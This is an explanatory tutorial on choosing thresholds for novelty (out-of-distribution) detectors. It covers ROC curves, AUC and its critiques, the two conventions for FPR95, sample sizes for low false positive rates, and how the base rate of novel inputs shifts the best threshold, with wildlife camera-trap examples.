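# Setting the Threshold of a Novelty Detector: ROC Analysis, Balanced Test Sets and the Base Rate of Novel Samples

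## What a novelty detector decides, and the terms used to score it

A novelty detector scores how different an input is from its training data, and a threshold on that score sorts inputs into known and novel. Much of the literature calls it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Engineers usually attach one to a classifier, because an ordinary classifier picks a label from a fixed list whatever the input is. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as some dish.

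Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained a classifier on wildlife-camera photographs of ten groups of African animals, including elephant, buffalo, rhino, lion, hyena and wildebeest. They then tested it on photographs of animals outside those groups, including 36,219 of zebras, 21,527 of giraffes and 938 of aardvarks. Without a novelty detector, the classifier gives every giraffe one of its ten labels. Huo and colleagues made the test harder by choosing outside species that resemble the listed ones. For example, a giraffe's spotted coat looks like a leopard's in some light.

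A known class is one present in training. A held-out class is one the experimenter keeps out of training to stand in for novelty at test time. Whether an animal's class is known or held out depends only on the training set. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) built a benchmark from Serengeti camera-trap photographs with zebra and giraffe among ten known categories and buffalo among fifteen novel ones, the opposite of Huo and colleagues' assignment.

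Training data can lack some classes for practical reasons. Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016), in *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, mention the tracking of bird movements. Observers can label only what they see from the ground in daylight, while the instruments also record at night and beyond the observers' view.

### Where the score comes from

The earlier layers of a neural classifier turn an image into a long list of numbers, called the feature vector, and similar images tend to have similar vectors. The last layer turns the vector into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive numbers that add up to one and look like probabilities.

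The simplest novelty score uses the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline because a classifier tends to produce a lower top probability for unfamiliar inputs. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, writes the score as one minus the top probability, so that a higher score means a more novel input. For example, a hypothetical classifier with the classes elephant, buffalo and lion might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a clear photograph of an elephant. The top softmax probability is then 0.94 and the novelty score is 0.06. For a giraffe, the logits might be 1, 2 and 0.5. The top probability, for "buffalo", is then only 0.63, and the novelty score is 0.37.

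These numbers rank inputs, but they are not the probability that the animal is new. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small difference between them can become a large difference in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got a predicted-class probability of 91%.

Other scores use distances between feature vectors instead of class probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the vectors of the training images, rescaled to unit length, and scores a new image by the distance to its k-th nearest stored vector. With k = 3 and nearest distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.4. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a variant that averages the k distances, which here gives 0.3. A related method that takes less computation averages the vectors of each class into one point and measures the distance to those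 points. Huo and colleagues use such class means as one part of their detector.

Neither kind of score measures novelty itself. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study insects, where an unknown species can lie so close to a known one that the classifier confidently mistakes it for that species. Their base score is the sum of a penalty for low top probability and a penalty for distance from the mean of the predicted species, and they combine it with further evidence. A detector can also mistake a known class for a novel one. Huo and colleagues point out that infrared night photographs look very different from the daylight pictures a model may have trained on, yet the animals in them still belong to known classes. Tematelewo counts such images as a separate type, environmental novelty. From here on, an input is called novel if its class was absent from training.

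### Why a score needs a threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold t and a rule before the software can use a score of 0.37 to decide whether to label the giraffe a buffalo, discard the picture or send it to a ranger. The rule is to flag the input as novel if its score is t or higher, and otherwise to keep the classifier's label.

The scale of the score offers little guidance on where to set the threshold. With three classes, the largest softmax probability is at least one third, so one minus that probability is at most two thirds. The distance between two unit vectors ranges from 0 to 2. Vinokurov and Weinshall's final score is the number of classifiers in an ensemble that vote "novel", so its maximum depends on the size of the ensemble. A threshold of one half would mean something different for each score.

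Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, call the choice of threshold "a safety-critical design choice" because it determines how the detector performs on new images. They note that researchers often test one detector against several novel datasets and let the threshold vary between them, whereas a deployed detector needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows what kinds of novel samples it will receive.

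Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but also flags more known ones by mistake. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice of threshold should depend on how serious it is, in the task at hand, to miss a novel input or to flag a known one. The ROC curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold.

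### The class-split protocol

Researchers have no samples of truly unforeseen inputs, so they simulate them by splitting the classes of a labelled dataset into known and held-out classes. They train only on images from the known classes, then score a mixture of fresh images from those classes and images from the held-out classes. Because the images are labelled, they can check every decision. Feeney and colleagues call this the "k-classes-out" paradigm.

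Yang and colleagues illustrate it with the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, training on six and holding out four. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists other standard splits, such as 50 known and 50 held-out classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection, or 20 known and 180 held-out classes of TinyImageNet. Hendrycks and Gimpel did the same with text, training a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and holding out five.

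The known images in the test mixture must be new to the classifier, or they will look more familiar than real inputs would. Camera traps make this harder because they shoot in bursts. The Serengeti cameras take three frames, one second apart, so Tematelewo kept all eligible frames of a burst together in either the training set or the test set. Huo and colleagues grouped near-identical images by computer and tested on one image from each group.

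Even with clean splits, the protocol may overstate a detector's performance. Feeney and colleagues argue that datasets built for object classification show one large, well-framed object per image, which makes novelty easier to spot than in a cluttered scene.

Here, a balanced test set is one with as many novel samples as known ones. Having the same number of images in every class does not guarantee this. In the 20/180 split, it would give nine novel images for each known one, and the experimenter would have to discard most of the novel images to balance the set. *ProtoGCD* (2025) sets the ratio of known to novel test samples at 1:1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) also uses equal numbers, to allow a fair comparison with an earlier detector.

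A metric's formula can also assume equal proportions of known and novel samples when the test set has unequal numbers of them, so you can't detect the assumption from the sample counts alone. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) defines "detection accuracy" as the best accuracy over all thresholds when known and novel samples each have a probability of 0.5. The "detection error" in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same assumption.

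### The table of outcomes

Suppose the three-class classifier from above goes through a balanced test of 20 photographs, ten of known animals and ten of held-out ones, and yields these invented novelty scores:

- Known: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.41
- Novel: 0.12, 0.22, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.65

With the threshold at 0.30, the 20 decisions fall into four cells.

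| | Flagged as novel | Passed as known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly novel | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Truly known | 1 (false positive) | 9 (true negatives) | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. Other fields call it recall or sensitivity.
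- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of known inputs that it wrongly flags: 1 of 10, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly novel: 8 of 9, or 89%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 17 of 20, or 85%. On a balanced test set it coincides with balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR.

A threshold's operating point is the pair (FPR, TPR) it produces, here (10%, 80%). Lowering the threshold to 0.20 catches a ninth novel animal but adds a second false alarm, which moves the operating point to (20%, 90%). Raising it to 0.45 removes every false alarm but misses half of the novel animals.

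### The base rate

TPR is calculated from only the novel row of the table, and FPR from only the known row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many inputs of each kind there are. The base rate, written π and also called prevalence, is the share of the detector's inputs that are truly novel. It is 50% in the table because the experimenter chose equal numbers of novel and known animals. If the same detector, at the same threshold, received the ten novel animals and 990 known ones instead of ten, the base rate would be 1%. At an FPR of 10%, the detector would raise 99 false alarms along with its 8 correct ones, and precision would drop from 89% to about 7%, although TPR and FPR would be unchanged.

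The share of novel samples in a published test set depends on how its builders assembled it, and it varies widely. The newsgroup test of Hendrycks and Gimpel is about 16% novel. Huo and colleagues list 79,820 known test images for their African classifier and 268,957 from outside species, so 77% of the images are novel. Neither percentage estimates how often novel samples appear in practice, such as when a new species passes a camera. Tematelewo's setting is closer to that of a deployed system. A fraction α of the images in the stream is novel, and α is unknown to the system and may be zero.

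### Which class counts as positive

From here on, the novel class is the positive class, a higher score means more novel, and FPR is the share of known inputs that the detector flags. Much of the literature instead treats the known class as positive, including Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, *ProtoGCD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reviewed the field's metrics and found papers using each convention and some that never state their choice.

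Under the known-positive convention, the same 20 decisions give a TPR of 90% (nine of ten known animals accepted), an FPR of 20% (two of ten novel animals accepted) and a precision of 82% (nine of the 11 accepted animals were known). Figures from papers that use this convention convert as follows.

| Published with known as positive | Equivalent with novel as positive |
|---|---|
| TPR | 1 − FPR |
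| FPR | 1 − TPR |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 1 − TPR, at an FPR of 5% |
| True negative rate at 95% TPR | TPR, at an FPR of 5% |
| Precision | Needs the counts, or both rates and the share of novel samples |
| Accuracy, AUC | Unchanged |

As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positive and negative classes leaves the AUC unchanged if every score is also multiplied by −1, because this does not affect whether the positive sample in each pair scores higher. The direction of the score still needs checking, since its name may not show it. *ProtoGCD* interprets the AUC as the probability that a positive sample gets a higher "OOD score" than a negative one, but its positives are the known samples, so this interpretation makes sense only if the score rises with familiarity.

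Most of the confusion comes from FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) distinguishes two versions of it and notes that studies which cite one another switch between them without saying so. If novel is the positive class, an FPR95 of 20% means that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 20% of known ones. If known is the positive class, it means that the detector wrongly flags 5% of known inputs and misses 20% of novel ones. These are different operating points, and one cannot be calculated from the other without the rest of the ROC curve. In a stream where nearly every input is known, flagging 20% of known inputs instead of 5% produces four times as many false alarms.

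### Neighbouring names for the task

Four research fields work on this problem under different names, with these differences of emphasis:

- Novelty detection looks for classes absent from training and, in the account of Yang and colleagues, values them as material to learn from.
- Anomaly detection treats the normal data as a single whole and looks for any departure from it, often a fault or a fraud.
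- Open-set recognition asks the system to reject unknown classes and also to name the known ones correctly.
- Out-of-distribution detection, for classifiers, shares that double aim, but its benchmarks traditionally bring in a different dataset to serve as novel, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

Writers do not apply these distinctions consistently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes novelty detection as open-set recognition with one known class, while Yang and colleagues allow many known classes. In *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), if horses are the normal class, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. By 2024, Miyai and colleagues judged that the boundary between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection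 had effectively disappeared, at least for research built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a vast set of images and text. The pretraining data for such a model may well have included giraffes. They therefore define the known classes as those the user lists and treat anything else as novel, even if it appeared in the pretraining data.

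## The ROC curve, the AUC and the rules for picking a threshold

The ROC curve plots a detector's FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis at every possible threshold. Radar engineers devised it during the Second World War, and its full name, receiver operating characteristic, refers to their receivers.

### Drawing the curve from ten photographs

The ROC curve can be traced with ten of the invented photographs from the test above, five known and five novel, sorted by novelty score from highest to lowest. The threshold starts above all ten scores and drops past one photograph at a time. Each novel photograph it passes adds 0.2 to the TPR and moves the curve up, while each known one adds 0.2 to the FPR and moves the curve right.

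| Threshold | Photograph just flagged | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.65 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | novel | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.58 | novel | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.48 | novel | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.41 | known | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.37 | novel | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.24 | known | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.22 | novel | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.19 | known | 60% | 100% | 40% |
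| 0.11 | known | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.05 | known | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The result is a staircase from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the score is unrelated to novelty, the detector flags the same share of both classes at any threshold, apart from chance variation, so the curve follows the diagonal.

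If a known and a novel photograph have the same score, the ROC staircase could go up first or right first. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) replaces the two steps with one diagonal segment.

### The area as a ranking probability

The area under this staircase consists of five columns, one for each known photograph, each a fifth wide. Their heights are 60%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100%, so the AUC is 4.4 / 5 = 0.88.

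The height of each column is the share of novel photographs that score higher than that known photograph. Three of the five novel photographs score higher than the known one at 0.41, four score higher than the one at 0.24, and all five score higher than each of the other three. That makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 of the 25 possible pairs, which is again 0.88. The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn novel sample scores higher than a randomly drawn known one, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call this quantity the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon statistic.

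This calculation does not depend on the number of samples in each class. Suppose the test had 500 known photographs instead of five, with a hundred at each of the five known scores. Each step to the right would be 1/500 wide, but the steps would come a hundred at a time, so the staircase would have the same shape. TPR and FPR each involve only one class, so the curve, its area and every difference TPR − FPR stay the same whether novel samples make up half of the test set or a thousandth of it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) likewise note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a worthless detector has an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve, however, changes with the share of novel samples.

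The AUC does not depend on the proportion of novel samples, so a value measured on a balanced test set carries over to a stream where novelty is rare, provided that each class contains the same kind of samples in both. If the 495 extra photographs were mostly infrared night shots, the scores of the known samples would be distributed differently and the curve would change. This independence also means that the AUC does not show how many false alarms the stream will produce.

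### An example with two bell curves

Ten photographs give a jagged ROC curve, and a smooth model shows the threshold rules more clearly. Suppose detector A gives known inputs scores that follow the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives novel inputs scores that follow N(2,1). Real scores rarely follow normal distributions this closely, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Negative scores are not a problem because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores.

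Write Φ(x) for the share of N(0,1) that lies below x. Then, at threshold t:

- FPR = 1 − Φ(t)
- TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

The AUC is the probability that a random novel sample scores higher than a random known one. The two scores are independent and normal, so their difference, novel minus known, is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The difference is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) ≈ 0.921.

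### Rules for choosing the threshold

Youden's J is TPR − FPR, the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, interprets it as the extra share of positives that a threshold flags, compared with random selection that flags the same share of negatives. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the same threshold maximizes both.

Lowering t slightly raises the TPR in proportion to the height of the novel bell curve at t, and the FPR in proportion to the height of the known one. The slope of the ROC curve is the first height divided by the second, which for detector A equals exp(2t − 2). While the slope is above 1, lowering the threshold raises the TPR more than the FPR, so J rises. J peaks where the slope is 1, at t = 1, where the two bell curves cross. There the TPR is 84.1%, the FPR is 15.9%, and J is 68.3%.

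Other common rules fix one of the error rates or balance the two in some other way:

- Accept 95% of known samples. This caps the FPR at 5% and needs no novel samples.
- Detect 95% of novel samples. This caps the misses at 5%, whatever the cost in false alarms.
- G-mean: maximize the square root of TPR × (1 − FPR).
- Equal error rate: make the FPR equal to the share of novel samples missed, 1 − TPR.
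- Nearest to the corner: minimize the straight-line distance to the top left corner of the plot.
- F1: maximize 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

| Rule | Threshold for detector A | FPR | TPR | Depends on the class ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | No |
| G-mean | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | No |
| Equal error rate | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | No |
| Nearest to the corner | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | No |
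| Accept 95% of known | 1.645 | 5.0% | 63.9% | No |
| Detect 95% of novel | 0.355 | 36.1% | 95.0% | No |
| F1, equal class sizes | 0.84 | 20.0% | 87.6% | Yes |

Only F1 uses raw counts from both classes, because it includes precision. With ten known samples for each novel one, the threshold that maximizes F1 for detector A moves from 0.84 to 1.73, although the detector has not changed. Accuracy also depends on the ratio of known to novel samples, as does any rule that flags a fixed number of inputs, such as the 20 highest-scoring photographs of the day. The next section covers how far the best threshold should move as novel samples become rare.

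The four rules agree on t = 1 only because detector A's two bell curves are mirror images of each other. Known inputs come from a short list of classes, while novel inputs can be anything, so novel scores may well spread more widely. Suppose detector B gives known inputs scores from N(0, 1), as before, and novel inputs scores from N(3.16, 2²). Its equal-error threshold is 1.05, the point nearest the corner is at 1.23, G-mean peaks at 1.39 and J peaks at 1.45. The FPR is 14.6% at 1.05 and 7.3% at 1.45, so choosing the threshold by J instead of equal error halves the false alarms.

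Maximizing J does not always single out one threshold. In the table of ten photographs, J reaches its maximum of 60% at three thresholds. At 0.48, the detector raises no false alarms but misses two of the five novel animals. At 0.22, it misses none but flags two of the five known animals. J is the same at both thresholds, but a ranger who has to look at every flagged picture probably wouldn't consider them equally good.

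### The two meanings of FPR95

As explained above, FPR95 has two versions, depending on whether novel or known samples are the positive class. Mittag and colleagues take the anomalous samples as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of clean samples flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, takes the known samples as positive but describes the result as a measure of false alarms. With that choice, FPR95 measures misses, because the false positives are novel inputs that pass as known.

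For detector A, both versions give 36.1% by symmetry, but at very different thresholds, 0.355 and 1.645. For detector B, the two percentages differ.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs | 0.355 | −0.13 |
| Known inputs flagged there (FPR95, novel as positive) | 36.1% | 55.1% |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs | 1.645 | 1.645 |
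| Novel inputs missed there (FPR95, known as positive) | 36.1% | 22.4% |

Detector A has the lower FPR95 if novel is the positive class, and detector B has the lower FPR95 if known is. A reader who compares FPR95 values from two papers can therefore pick the wrong detector if the papers chose different positive classes, even when both measured correctly.

The version that treats known samples as positive has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on known samples, which an engineer has. The other version needs novel samples that resemble the ones the detector will encounter.

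### What the AUC leaves out

Detector B's numbers were chosen to give it the same AUC as detector A. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of 20%. Above that rate A catches slightly more novel inputs, while below it B catches more, and B's lead grows as the FPR falls.

| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.3% | 39.0% |
| 0.1% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| 1% | 37.2% | 66.2% |
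| 10% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 97.7% | 94.3% |

The AUC is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, each with equal weight. More than half of detector A's AUC (0.497 out of 0.921) comes from the right half of the plot, where the detector flags at least half of the known inputs. Nobody would run a wildlife camera or a virus scanner at such high false positive rates. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports from discussions with anti-virus specialists that tolerable rates are around one in ten thousand or lower. In the top row of the table, detector B catches nine times as many novel inputs as A.

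ROC curves often cross. Hand expects this because researchers mostly compare detectors of similar quality, often small modifications of one another. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets.

Baranovski gives a small example in which the model with the higher AUC leads to a worse decision. Two models, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.72, rank the same ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. The lender has funds for three loans. The top three under the 0.80 model include a defaulter, while the top three under the 0.72 model all repay. The 0.80 model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where nobody gets a loan under either model.

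Detectors with similar AUCs can have very different false alarm rates when their thresholds are set to catch the same share of faults, as the results of Mittag and colleagues show. They trained a software agent to land a simulated spacecraft, injected nine kinds of fault into its flights, and ran eight detectors on the recordings. Their best detector for a jammed engine control had an AUC of 0.919, and their best for a sudden change in how the craft moves had an AUC of 0.927. At the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty moments, the first detector flagged 51% of the clean moments and the second flagged 17%.

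They also found that a high AUC did not guarantee a quick alarm. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, took an average of 272 time steps out of a possible 334 to cross its own alarm threshold. The runner-up, with an AUC of 0.839, took 49. The slower detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to any clean sample in a validation set, and most faulty moments scored below that until late in the flight. The threshold was too high, but that did not lower the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank faulty moments above clean ones.

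Two alternatives to the full AUC still use the ROC curve but give some false positive rates more weight than others. Partial AUC takes the area only up to a chosen false positive rate and divides it by that rate, so that a perfect detector still scores 1. Up to an FPR of 10%, detector A has a partial AUC of 0.59 and detector B has one of 0.75, a difference that the full AUC did not show. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) treats partial AUC as a special case of weighted AUC, in which the user decides how much each false positive rate counts. Škvára and colleagues also describe a version with weights of 1/FPR, which emphasises low false positive rates but still includes the rest of the curve.

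TPR at a fixed low FPR is an even simpler measure, since it is one row of the table above. It is the number that matters for someone who already knows how many false alarms are tolerable. Škvára and colleagues found that measures emphasizing low false positive rates matched practitioners' needs better than the full AUC did. They also warn that none of these measures, including the AUC, is informative if the anomalies used to compare detectors differ in kind from those that appear later.

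### Hand's objection and the reply

The complaints so far concern which part of the curve the AUC covers. Hand argued in 2009 that the AUC has a deeper fault in how it handles the costs of false positives and false negatives.

Let C_miss be the loss from a missed novel input and C_false the loss from a false alarm. At threshold t, the average loss per input is C_miss × π × (1 − TPR) + C_false × (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the share of novel inputs. The threshold that minimizes this loss is the score at which the probability of novelty equals C_false / (C_false + C_miss). For detector A with equal class sizes, that score is 1 if the two losses are equal and −0.15 if C_miss is ten times C_false. For a given π, each threshold minimizes the average loss for exactly one ratio of C_miss to C_false.

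Someone who does not know the cost ratio could average the minimum cost over a range of plausible ratios. Hand showed that this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) if each threshold is weighted by the density of all scores there. Ranking detectors by AUC is then the same as ranking them by this average cost. But the density of scores depends on the detector, so the weight on each cost ratio changes from one detector to the next.

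With normally distributed scores and equal class sizes, detector A's AUC puts 23% of its weight on cases where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker detector, with novel scores from N(1,1), the figure is 2%. Yet how bad it is to miss a new species depends on the species and the park, not on the software. Hand likens comparing detectors by AUC to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

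Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for all detectors and rescales the result from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). The default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs. Hand asks researchers who know more about the costs to use their own distribution and also report H under the default. Unlike the AUC, H depends on the class proportions. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists H as one of only three existing metrics that rank models consistently with their total misclassification cost.

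The default puts about 95% of its weight on cases where neither mistake costs more than ten times as much as the other, which is a strong assumption for a detector of rare and possibly dangerous inputs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that the intuition behind H is opaque, because even a uniform distribution of cost ratios is concentrated near equal costs when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

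Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his premise that the user always sets the best threshold for the costs. They consider this too optimistic, because users may know nothing of ROC curves and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one on new data. If the user instead picks a sample at random and uses its score as the threshold, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected cost is still a linear function of the AUC. The average is taken over the choice of sample and the cost ratio, and neither distribution depends on the detector. With equal class sizes the expected cost is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, on a scale where the cost equals the error rate if both kinds of mistake count the same. Even a detector that ranks the samples perfectly has an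 expected cost of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold can still misclassify samples.

In their version, the AUC is a linear rescaling of the mean balanced accuracy over a set of thresholds, with one in each gap between neighbouring samples and one at either end. In the example of ten photographs, the 11 thresholds have a mean balanced accuracy of 67%, and the best reaches 80%.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, then restated the objection without reference to costs. If each score is a probability of belonging to the positive class, the AUC is a linear function of expected accuracy over a distribution of probability thresholds, and that distribution again differs between classifiers. They allow one exception, for screening, where resources permit checking only a fixed share of all cases. Different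 classifiers should then have different thresholds, and the AUC becomes coherent. Using it then means treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

The dispute therefore depends on how the user will set the threshold. Baranovski agrees with Flach and colleagues on the AUC as a measure of ranking and with Hand on the AUC as an average over costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend first choosing a threshold-setting method that fits what the user knows about the conditions of use, and then comparing expected costs under that method. Neither side claims that the AUC should decide between two detectors when the operating conditions are known. For example, an engineer who can tolerate one false alarm per thousand known inputs can compare the detectors' TPRs at that false alarm rate, without using an average.

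### How many known samples a low false positive rate needs

Detectors are hard to compare at a low FPR because the left end of an ROC curve depends on very few samples. With 1,000 known samples, the FPR moves in steps of 0.1%, and a single known sample with an unusually high score determines where the first step falls.

Suppose that a detector raises no false alarm on n known samples. If its true FPR were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. With 95% confidence, then, the true FPR is below about 3/n, and the data cannot support a stronger claim:

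| Known samples, none flagged | Upper bound on the FPR (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In the test with 20 photographs, a threshold of 0.45 removed every false alarm, but a detector that flags a quarter of all known animals could still produce that result by chance. Testing 1,000 known samples without a false alarm is not enough to establish an FPR below 0.3%, and one false alarm among them raises that bound to 0.47%. Establishing the anti-virus tolerance of one false alarm in ten thousand takes about 30,000 known samples with no false alarms.

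The TPR at a very low FPR is therefore also uncertain. If detector A's threshold is set at the highest of 1,000 known scores, that score would fall between about 2.7 and 4.05 in 95% of repetitions with fresh samples. The detector would catch 25% of novel inputs at the lower end and 2% at the upper end. A published TPR at 0.1% FPR, measured on 1,000 known samples, may thus depend more on which samples were drawn than on the detector.

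The formula assumes independent samples. Camera-trap frames from the same burst are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames shot in bursts of three are closer to 1,000 independent samples than to 3,000. The formula also assumes that only one detector was tested. If a researcher tries 20 detectors and keeps the one that happened to raise no false alarm, the bound no longer holds.

Adding novel samples does not make the FPR estimate more precise, because the FPR is measured only on known images. A balanced test set of 2,000 images has only 1,000 of those. Known images are usually easier to collect, and the ROC curve does not depend on the class ratio, so there is no need to keep the set balanced when more known images are available.

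## How the base rate of novel samples moves the best threshold

At the threshold t = 1, which maximizes Youden's J, detector A flags 84.1% of novel inputs and 15.9% of known ones. On a balanced test set, 84.1% of its alarms are correct. Suppose the same detector, with the same threshold, processes 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show novel animals. It raises about 84 correct alarms and about 1,571 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is now 5.1%, although its operating point on the ROC curve has not moved.

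### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision is the probability that an input is novel, given that the detector flagged it. Bayes' rule turns this around: it equals the probability of a flag given a novel input, times the probability of a novel input, divided by the overall probability of a flag. The first of these is the TPR and the second is the base rate π. The detector raises a flag either on a novel input, with probability π × TPR, or on a known one, with probability (1 − π) × FPR. So:

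precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of correct alarms per false one:

correct alarms : false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

For detector A at t = 1, TPR / FPR is 5.3, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an input is novel by 5.3, whatever they were before. On the balanced test, the odds go from 1:1 to 5.3:1, which gives the precision of 84.1%. At a base rate of 1%, they go from 1:99 to about 1:19. If one input in a million is novel, only about one alarm in 190,000 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the TPR has to be 99 times the FPR.

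*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%, a rate described as plausible for a general stream of content. At that rate, one single detector has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of detectors has a precision of only 13% because its false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. This result reverses the paper's earlier interpretation of how the two compare, and the paper recommends that practitioners derive thresholds from their own base rate.

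### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Precision, the fraction of alarms that are for novel inputs, isn't enough to choose a threshold. Raising detector A's threshold always increases both its precision and the number of novel inputs it misses, so the choice also depends on C_miss and C_false, the losses from a missed novel input and from a false alarm.

Suppose the threshold drops slightly, so that the TPR rises by a small amount u and the FPR by a small amount v. Averaged over all inputs, the loss from misses falls by C_miss × π × u, and the loss from false alarms rises by C_false × (1 − π) × v. Lowering the threshold pays off as long as u / v, the slope of the ROC curve at that point, is larger than

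R = (1 − π) × C_false / (π × C_miss)

The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals R. Detector A's slope at threshold t is exp(2t − 2), so its best threshold is t = 1 + ln(R) / 2.

| Base rate | False alarms that one miss is worth | R | Best threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 2.10 | 46.1% | 1.8% | 74% |
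| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 1.80 | 57.9% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 49.95 | 2.96 | 17.0% | 0.16% | 10% |

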